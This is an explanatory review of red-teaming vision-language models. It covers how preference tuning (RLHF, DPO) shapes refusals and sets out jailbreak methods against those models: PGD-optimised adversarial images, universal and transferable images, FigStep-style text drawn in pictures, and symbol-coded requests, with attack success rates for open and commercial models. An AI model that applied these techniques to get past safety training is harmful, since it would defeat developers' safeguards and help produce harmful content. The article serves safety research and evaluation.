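# Red-teaming vision-language models and the effect of preference tuning on their resistance to image and text attacks

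## What does preference tuning do to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a scanned contract and ask what a clause means. Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, a large language model, which writes the answer, and a small network that connects the two. The language model can write harmful text as readily as harmless text, so developers train VLMs to refuse some requests. One of the main ways to do this is preference tuning, in which the developer trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

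An attacker can sometimes get past a VLM's refusal by rewording the question or by altering only the picture. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do, and researchers use it to check whether preference tuning has made a VLM harder to misuse. The results are hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the model the tuning changed and what the developers meant by a "better" response.

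### From a picture to an answer

LLaVA, a research model, has about the simplest design of any VLM, and much of the later work on attacks and safety training uses its successor, LLaVA-1.5. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA from two existing models. They took the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and connected it to Vicuna, an open chat language model, through a single matrix called the projection layer.

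The encoder divides a picture into a grid of square patches and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which adapts LLaVA-1.5 to a second language, reports 576 vectors per image (a 24 by 24 grid), each with 1,024 numbers. The projection layer converts each vector into an image token, a vector of 5,120 numbers, which is the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model converts the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up their vectors in its ordinary table. It then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence and writes the answer one token at a time.

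In symbols, the probability that the model gives a particular answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the whole input (image and text together), $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Every training method below raises or lowers the logarithm of this probability for particular answers.

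Text tokens must come from a fixed vocabulary, but image tokens can take a near-continuous range of values, so an attacker can make slight changes to the language model's input by slightly changing the pixels.

Later models have kept the basic design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels a side. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the same three modules in a much larger family of open models. Qwen3-VL's connecting network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

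Developers rarely train all the parts at once. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen, meaning they never changed its weights. They first trained only the projection layer, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about pictures. The Qwen Team also trained only the connecting network at first, but then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on roughly two trillion tokens. Frozen encoders are common in the research models used for most safety experiments, but newer systems may not have one.

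### What SFT and RLHF optimise

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses inputs paired with a single good answer. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, as the average over the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

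Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Minimising this loss makes the given answer more likely, so a developer who wants refusals can supply them as the good answers. But the data contain no bad answers, so training lowers the probability of a harmful answer only because probabilities must sum to one, and it may lower the probability of any other unchosen text just as much.

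Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings the bad answers in. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, it starts from a model that has already had SFT. That model produces two answers to each input, and people mark which they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r(x, y)$ that agrees with those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

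$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the winning answer $y_w$ to the losing answer $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1.5 and 1.0 give 0.62, and so do scores of 101.5 and 101.

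In the last step the VLM itself learns to write answers with high scores, under a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the tuned model's distribution of answers differs from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a model tuned without the penalty can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

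Because text consists of separate tokens, the reward model's score cannot be backpropagated through a generated answer. Developers therefore use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model's weights in limited steps towards the answers that scored well. PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward, so a training run has to hold four networks: the model being tuned, the reward model, the critic and the reference model.

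### DPO, with one example worked through

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the input alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss made only of probabilities that the two models can compute. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $\Delta(y)$, for how far an answer's log-probability has moved from its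 value under the reference model:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of inputs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The other symbols mean the same as before. Rafailov and colleagues developed the method on text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *SPA-VL*, a collection of safety preferences for VLMs, but $x$ is an image and a question.

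For example, if training has raised the log-probability of a pair's preferred answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$, is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$.

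The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, contains two opposite pushes of equal weight. One raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. The weight on both is $\beta$ times one minus the preference probability, here about 0.038. At other stages the same arithmetic gives:

| Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | Scaled margin | Preference probability | Loss | Weight on the push |
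|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.062 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Training changes the model most on response pairs that it ranks in the wrong order, and very little on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

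In the fourth row, the preferred answer has become less likely than it was, yet the loss is as low as in the second row, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, but both answers depend on the same weights, so a change that lowers the probability of the rejected answer can lower that of the preferred one too.

The 0.62 is also not the chance that the model will refuse. Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal with an initial log-probability of −20, and the rejected answer is a harmful reply at −10. The changes in the example bring them to −18 and −13. The harmful reply is still about 150 times as likely as the refusal, down from about 22,000 times. The DPO loss measures change from the reference model, so two models with the same loss can behave quite differently if their initial probabilities differed.

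DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO keeps training on the model's own latest answers. *WMVLM* (2026), which trains a VLM to evaluate image watermarks, reports that DPO saves memory but gives up exploration. The paper prefers a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one input and scores each against the group's average, without a critic. GRPO does not determine what the model is rewarded for. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* uses it with task accuracy as the reward and no human preferences, so a model that has been through "reinforcement learning" may have had no safety training in that stage.

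### Which weights the tuning reaches

Neither RLHF nor DPO specifies which part of the VLM should change. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues followed LLaVA's practice of freezing the encoder and tuning the projection layer and the language model. The encoder therefore produces the same features from a given picture before and after tuning, so any improvement comes from how the projection layer and language model process those features.

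Zhang and colleagues also tried tuning the language model alone, without the projection layer. This made hardly any difference on text-only tests. On a test with images, the DPO-tuned model gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the prompts when the projection layer was also trained and 1.64% when it was not. They suggest that training this layer helps the model detect harmful content in pictures, but the evidence is slight. The percentages are consistent with 168 prompts in each of the test's four parts, which would mean 4 harmful answers with the layer trained and 11 without. The corresponding counts for PPO would be 5 and 6.

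### What counts as the better answer

The DPO loss has no safety term, so the effect of tuning depends on the criterion annotators used to compare responses. If they marked refusals of harmful requests as better, the model moves towards refusing such requests, but the same procedure would train it to comply if the labels were swapped.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe RLHF-V* that two early preference-tuned VLMs, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, aimed to reduce hallucination, the habit of describing things that are not in the picture. For RLHF-V, people corrected the false segments of answers, and for LLaVA-RLHF, the developers gave the reward model extra factual information. Both efforts made answers more trustworthy, but neither dealt explicitly with harmful requests. Ji and colleagues also cite earlier findings that making a VLM more helpful can make it less safe. This can happen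 because a full and accurate reply to a harmful request is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

Zhang and colleagues combined both considerations into one label. They had another model, GPT-4V, compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept only consistent verdicts. A single label per pair is simple to train on, but it doesn't show which consideration decided the verdict. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

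Ji and colleagues instead collected two judgments on each pair, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Their safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A bare refusal earns 0 or 1, and the top scores go to answers that also warn and explain. They then trained the model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Separate judgments show where helpfulness and safety conflict, but they require more annotation, and Ji and colleagues report that training was highly unstable.

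### Two failures under one word

Papers on VLMs use "vulnerable" to describe two problems that need different remedies. In the first, the model complies with a harmful request it was trained to refuse, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak. In the second, the model misreads an altered image, and the request itself may be harmless.

In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) give an example of an image attack. LLaVA correctly described a photograph of a tray with a sandwich and fries. After they added noise too faint for a person to notice, it described a man on a skateboard. This attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer would do, whereas a targeted attack forces a particular output. Untargeted attacks usually use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a small change to the pixels that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from the original.

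Liu and colleagues' remedy is also a form of preference tuning, but it shares little with safety tuning except the loss. The preferred answer is the model's own description of the clean picture, and the rejected answer is its description of the attacked one. They train only the image encoder, which Zhang and colleagues froze. Because DPO can make the model rely on the text and neglect the image, they add a second loss term that trains the model to give the clean picture's description when it receives the attacked picture.

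Success at resisting image noise does not carry over to refusing harmful requests, or vice versa. An encoder that resists noise will still pass on a harmful instruction printed in the picture, and a model that refuses every harmful request may still misidentify a sandwich as a skateboarder. Some attacks involve both problems, adding noise to an image to get past the language model's refusals. A tester can still distinguish the two failures by whether the correct response was a refusal or the same description the model gave before the noise was added. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between jailbreaks and hallucinations, based on intent and what triggers them, but blurs it by also calling jailbreaking a structural hallucination.

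### Access and attack success rate

How an attacker can search for a jailbreak depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show which pixels to change and in which direction. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, in which the attacker develops the attack on a similar model and then tries it on the target. White-box access is the realistic assumption for models whose weights anyone can download, such as LLaVA.

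The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which a judge decides that the attack worked. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

The choice of test matters about as much. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98% for untuned LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench, a list of harmful text instructions, and 21% on MM-SafetyBench, where most questions come with images. They found 35% on MM-SafetyBench's text-only questions, but Ji and colleagues, who also removed the images, found 4% for the same model. A gap this large on the same model and benchmark must come from how the two groups posed the questions and judged the answers.

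## How are images optimised against a model?

Preference tuning changes a model's weights so that a harmful answer becomes less likely. An attacker who can download those weights can make the answer more likely again by changing the image. In the notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the developer adjusts $\theta$ and the attacker adjusts the image inside $x$. Both use gradients. The developer needs the model to refuse on every harmful input, so the attacker only has to find one on which it complies.

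### The attack loop

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture $x_0$, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and chooses a loss $L(x)$ that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. They run the model on the picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, working backwards from the answer through the language model, the projection layer and the image encoder. This is possible because every step is differentiable. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a differentiable path of this kind from the pixels to the language model's output.

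Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{B} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\;\; 0 \le x \le 1\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. The constraint set $\mathcal{B}$ holds every image the attacker may use. The expression $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a red value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A step can overshoot this range, so the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ moves any value outside it back to the nearest permitted one. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the step until the attack works or they give up. Developers can run the same loop during training to produce attacked images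 for the model to learn from.

### Why small changes add up

The update uses only the sign of each gradient because of the shape of the budget. For a small change $\delta$ to the picture, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, the best the attacker can do is move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in its helpful direction. The total effect is then

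$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \times n \times \text{mean}\,|g_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of values. LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels with three colours each, so $n = 338{,}688$. Suppose that the mean absolute gradient of an answer's log-probability is 0.0001. This figure is assumed for illustration and does not come from a measurement. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the first-order change in log-probability is $0.0314 \times 338{,}688 \times 0.0001 \approx 1.06$, which makes the answer about 2.9 times as likely. On average, each single value contributes only about three millionths.

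Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the changes that help the attack mostly cancel those that hinder it. If all the gradients had the assumed size, random signs would typically change the log-probability by about 0.002, roughly 580 times less than the attack does. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still be easy to attack.

A gain of 1.06 would not overturn a firm refusal. If the refusal was a thousand times as likely as the harmful answer, the attacker would have to close a gap of about 6.9. But the first-order formula holds only near the starting picture. Each new gradient can reveal directions that the first one missed, so attackers take many small steps instead of one large one. The budget stays the same however many steps they take.

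### Three objectives

PGD will lower whatever loss the attacker supplies. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, simply raised the probability of harmful text. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and minimised

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

with the picture as the only input. They added harmful requests later, when they tested the finished image. The idea comes from prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a frozen model to a task by learning an input for it. Here the 66 sentences serve as examples of the task.

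Carlini and colleagues instead optimised images to make the model output a chosen string. Their loss has the same form, but $y$ is a short harmful opening and $x$ includes the user's text. They target the opening because a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. Fixing the string also saves computation, since scoring it takes one pass through the model, while judging a free answer requires generating it token by token.

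However, a model can produce the string without giving a harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen word appeared anywhere in the output. In one of their text-only tests, the model swore at the user and then said it was joking, and this still counted as a success.

The encoder-feature objective ignores the answer altogether. If $f$ is the image encoder, the attacker minimises

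$$L(x) = -\|f(x) - f(x_0)\|_2^2$$

and so pushes the features as far as possible from those of the clean picture. This needs no harmful text and no pass through the language model, so each step is cheap. The gradient is exactly zero at $x_0$, where the distance is at its minimum, so the attacker has to start from a slightly randomised copy. Nothing in the loss steers the language model towards complying with a harmful request.

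If safety tuning freezes the encoder $f$, this last loss does not change. With the other two objectives, tuning can lower the attacker's starting probability and change the gradients during optimisation.

### One image per request, or one for all

An attacker can optimise a picture for a single request or look for a universal image that works with many. The universal version averages the loss over pairs of a request $t$ and a harmful answer $y$:

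$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(t,y)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, t)\big]$$

An attacker who optimises a separate image for each request can devote the whole budget to one goal, but has to repeat the search every time. A universal image has to satisfy many goals at once, but once found it can be reused without another search, even by people who could not have made it. Testers should try it on requests not used in the search, since otherwise they cannot tell whether it works generally or only on the requests it was optimised for. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images on 416 requests from AdvBench and tested them on 104 others.

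Many different images can get a model to comply with the same request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, optimised two different jailbreak images against Qwen3-VL-8B and then looked for a path between them. When they blended the two in a straight line, the loss rose to 5.26 near the middle, and only 12 of 21 sampled images worked. They then optimised a curved path, on which the loss never exceeded 0.0001 and all 21 sampled images worked. This demonstration used one pair of images on one model, but it suggests that a filter for known attack images would miss many others.

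### The experiments of 2023

Carlini and colleagues attacked four open research models: LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from random images and allowed very large changes to them. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every model. The average change needed, measured as the straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance from the starting image, was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two MiniGPT-4 versions, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the other models needed only about 3 to 4.5 times as much change.

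The average distance was 2.71 for a MiniGPT-4 version labelled as having had RLHF and 2.51 for one with instruction tuning only. The distances varied around those averages by about 2.1 and 1.5 respectively, so RLHF made no detectable difference here.

Qi and colleagues started from a photograph of a panda and optimised one universal image against MiniGPT-4 at each of several explicit perturbation budgets. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each instruction, and checked the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

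| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Attacked, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Attacked, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Attacked, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Attacked, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text instead | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

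The 66 sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crimes, but the image made the model produce more of both. Qi and colleagues had not expected it to generalise this far. In the last two columns, a larger budget sometimes lowered the success rate, which is possible because PGD was maximising the probability of the 66 sentences instead. The last column is the weakest evidence because its percentages fit three instructions with ten answers each, so the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% would amount to six answers. Even with the clean panda image, the model gave harmful answers to about half of the requests for disinformation or violence.

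Their most useful result on preference tuning came from a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, a language model trained extensively with RLHF. On 1,225 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, this version of LLaVA produced toxic output 9.2% of the time without an attack, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. Images optimised in the white-box attack raised these rates to 52.3% and 67.2% respectively, which narrowed the gap between the models from about 26 percentage points to 15.

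All of these models are now old. Schaeffer and colleagues later attacked 30 VLMs one at a time and jailbroke every one in fewer than 500 gradient steps. The attacks took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had been through safety training. But none of the VLMs had received safety training as a VLM, so the result does not measure the effect of preference tuning on images. For more recent open models, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench of 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% for InternVL3.5-8B and 98% for Gemma-3-12B.

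### Why text is harder to optimise

An attacker can adjust a pixel's colour gradually, but has to swap one text token for another. Following the gradient for a token's vector leads to a point between tokens, where no word exists. Text attacks therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then run the model on those candidates to see which ones help.

Qi and colleagues measured the difference by optimising text against the same 66 sentences. The text could be 32 tokens long, the same space that a picture takes up in MiniGPT-4, and did not have to make sense. Optimising it took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but the final loss was still higher than for the image with the tightest budget. The text attack even reduced harmful answers about violence, as the table shows.

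Carlini and colleagues asked whether text attacks were failing because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. The two text attacks they tried on Vicuna succeeded at most 8% of the time. They then used brute force to find inputs that worked on GPT-2, a small older model, and built test cases from them, so that every case had a known solution. The better attack solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens, so the attacks were at least partly to blame. Stronger text attacks soon followed, including greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which found suffixes that jailbroke several commercial chatbots. A model's resistance to current text attacks is therefore poor evidence that it will resist later ones.

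### Do the images work on other models?

An attacker who cannot download a model can optimise an image on an open one, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. In early tests by Qi and colleagues, an image made for MiniGPT-4 raised toxic output from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which used the same language model, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on the LLaVA version with Llama 2 Chat. These are the best results from four budgets for each pair of models, and they measure toxic language, which is a looser test than whether the model gives useful help with a harmful request.

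Schaeffer and colleagues tested transfer much more widely, on over 40 VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of research models that combine different encoders and language models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful each answer was. Images optimised on one VLM did not transfer to any other, even when both shared an encoder or a language model. The researchers then optimised single images against eight VLMs at once. Each image jailbroke all eight but no VLM outside the group.

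They found that images transferred only between nearly identical models. Starting from the same components, they trained one VLM on a dataset and others on that dataset plus extra data. An image made for the first VLM raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Images optimised against eight close relatives of a target at once worked almost perfectly on the target, with one exception. No image transferred to a model whose developers had trained the connecting network alone before training it together with the language model, so the connection between encoder and language model seems to matter a great deal.

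Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation using two networks that compute the same function but represent it internally in different coordinates, one rotated relative to the other. Both networks respond identically when an attacker changes the input. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, one network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the other's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $w$ holds the output weights and $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second change is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ the size of the first, and is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it. For LLaVA's image tokens, which have 5,120 dimensions, that is about 1%.

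Gupta and colleagues extend this proof to real VLMs by analogy. The attacker changes pixels, which are the same for every model, but they argue that an image reaches the language model through a connector specific to each VLM and so acts like a change to its internal state. To support this, they used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was highest on VLMs with the same language model. They also found that image attacks could transfer between two VLMs when their representations after the projection layer were closely aligned.

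Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another cause of poor transfer: an image has so many adjustable values that gradient descent can always find a solution that works only on the attacked models, and attacking eight models at once hardly narrows the choice. The number of adjustable values would then make images both easy to optimise and bad at transferring. *FORCE* (2025) similarly attributes poor transfer to images that depend on features specific to one model, where a slight change raises the loss sharply.

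### What changed in 2026

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to have made a single image that works across requests and models, using one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. To constrain the search, they randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image during optimisation and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded answers close in meaning to the target, not just those that matched its exact words. The image didn't have to resemble an ordinary photograph, and visible letter-like shapes appeared in it.

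They also changed the wording of the requests to encourage a compliant opening, so part of the effect could come from the text. On 315 requests from a benchmark called SafeBench, their tests with and without the image give these attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | Plain request | Changed wording alone | Changed wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 81.6 |
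| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9 | 51.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3 | 12.4 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0 | 7.6 | 66.0 |

The image clearly transferred to Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. On LLaVA-1.6, it had no effect beyond that of the changed wording, and the model already complied with most plain requests. An average over all the targets would hide this difference.

Cui and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who said that transferable attacks might exist. Schaeffer and colleagues' images could use any pattern of pixels and had to produce exact answers to unaltered requests. Cui and colleagues changed all three conditions, and restricting the image mattered most on some targets. Without the restrictions, success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 60.3% to 27.3%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the letter-like shapes work because many VLMs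 learn to read text in pictures. If so, the image transfers because it shows something that different models recognise, which would also fit Gupta and colleagues' account.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that lenient scoring inflated one earlier claim of transfer. The earlier study counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated its showcase example without an image, the model gave almost the same harmful answer. This objection applies less to Cui and colleagues, who used a classifier that looks for harmful content and reported results for plain requests.

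Their attack was much less effective against commercial models. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The attack had no clear effect on two larger models from 2025, with success going from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and falling from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and their surrogate, and they found better transfer from larger surrogates and to smaller targets. Differences in safety training or filtering could explain the gap just as well, and their experiments do not separate these causes.

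Zhang, Hu and colleagues report more success on newer commercial systems. Their images beat FigStep, an older method that writes the request into the picture, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each target model, they collect responses to existing jailbreak images and train two small classifiers on them. One predicts whether the model will answer at all, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. PGD then searches for images that both classifiers predict will succeed. The attacker never sees the target's weights but must query the model beforehand, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues and Cui and colleagues made their images without any responses from the target.

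## How do attacks work without access to the model's weights?

Most people who try to misuse a commercial VLM have only black-box access, so they search for a jailbreak by trial and error. Preference tuning makes refusals more likely on requests that resemble its training data. Attackers therefore try to express the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover.

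An attacker can convey the harmful meaning through words drawn inside the picture, a generated picture of the subject, or a story told in panels. The attacker can also split the meaning between the picture and the text, or put it entirely in the text and include a picture alongside. Developers replace commercial models within months, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the model's version.

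### Words drawn in the picture

A VLM whose refusal training used only typed requests may correctly read a harmful request in an image but not refuse it. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put each harmful request in an image and added a harmless typed instruction to complete what it showed. They tried 500 requests on six open models (two versions of LLaVA-1.5, three of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM). They made five attempts at each request, checked the answers by hand, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The average ASR was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when they typed the requests.

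The attack made the most difference on models that refused many typed requests. On the MiniGPT-4 version built on Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, success rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. On the version built on Vicuna-13B, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because that model already answered most typed requests. CogVLM's rise from 8.2% to 87.0% is misleading because the model handled text without a picture so badly that many of its replies to typed requests made no sense, and these counted as failed attacks.

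FigStep moves the request into the picture and also turns a question into a completion task. Gong and colleagues tested these changes separately on 50 requests, and the picture was a strong attack only in combination with the completion task. The full attack worked on 92% of requests for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 90% for the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. Typing all the same words as text lowered success to 60% and 30%. Putting the original question in the picture and asking the model to answer it lowered success to 0% and 26%.

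They also compared each model's last-layer vectors for harmful and harmless questions. The vectors formed separate groups when the questions were typed, but overlapped when the questions were in the FigStep format. This fits the idea that the two models' refusals depended on a distinction between harmful and harmless questions that did not carry over to text in images.

These results are out of date. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and drawn requests on 16 newer models. It combined 272 harmful goals with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying picture and both delivery methods, for 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 judged the answers. Typed requests succeeded on 50.7% of attempts and drawn ones on 40.6%. Misreading explains little of the gap, since the rates were 50.9% and 42.3% without the inputs that the models had misunderstood. The gap was under one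 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but over 34 for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Some developers may have added drawn requests to their safety training since 2023, but the benchmark cannot show whether they did.

An attacker can also draw the request in code. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) replaced each word with a symbol and supplied a picture of the key, so nothing was recognisably harmful until the model decoded the message. They also made a typed version, with nonsense words instead of symbols, to measure how much the picture contributed. Their requests came from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and the percentages for the coded attacks are consistent with 159 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attempts worked. It includes their rerun of FigStep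 and a substitution attack that hides the subject of the request.

| Model | Typed code | Drawn code | Substitution in text | Substitution in picture | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 10.1 |
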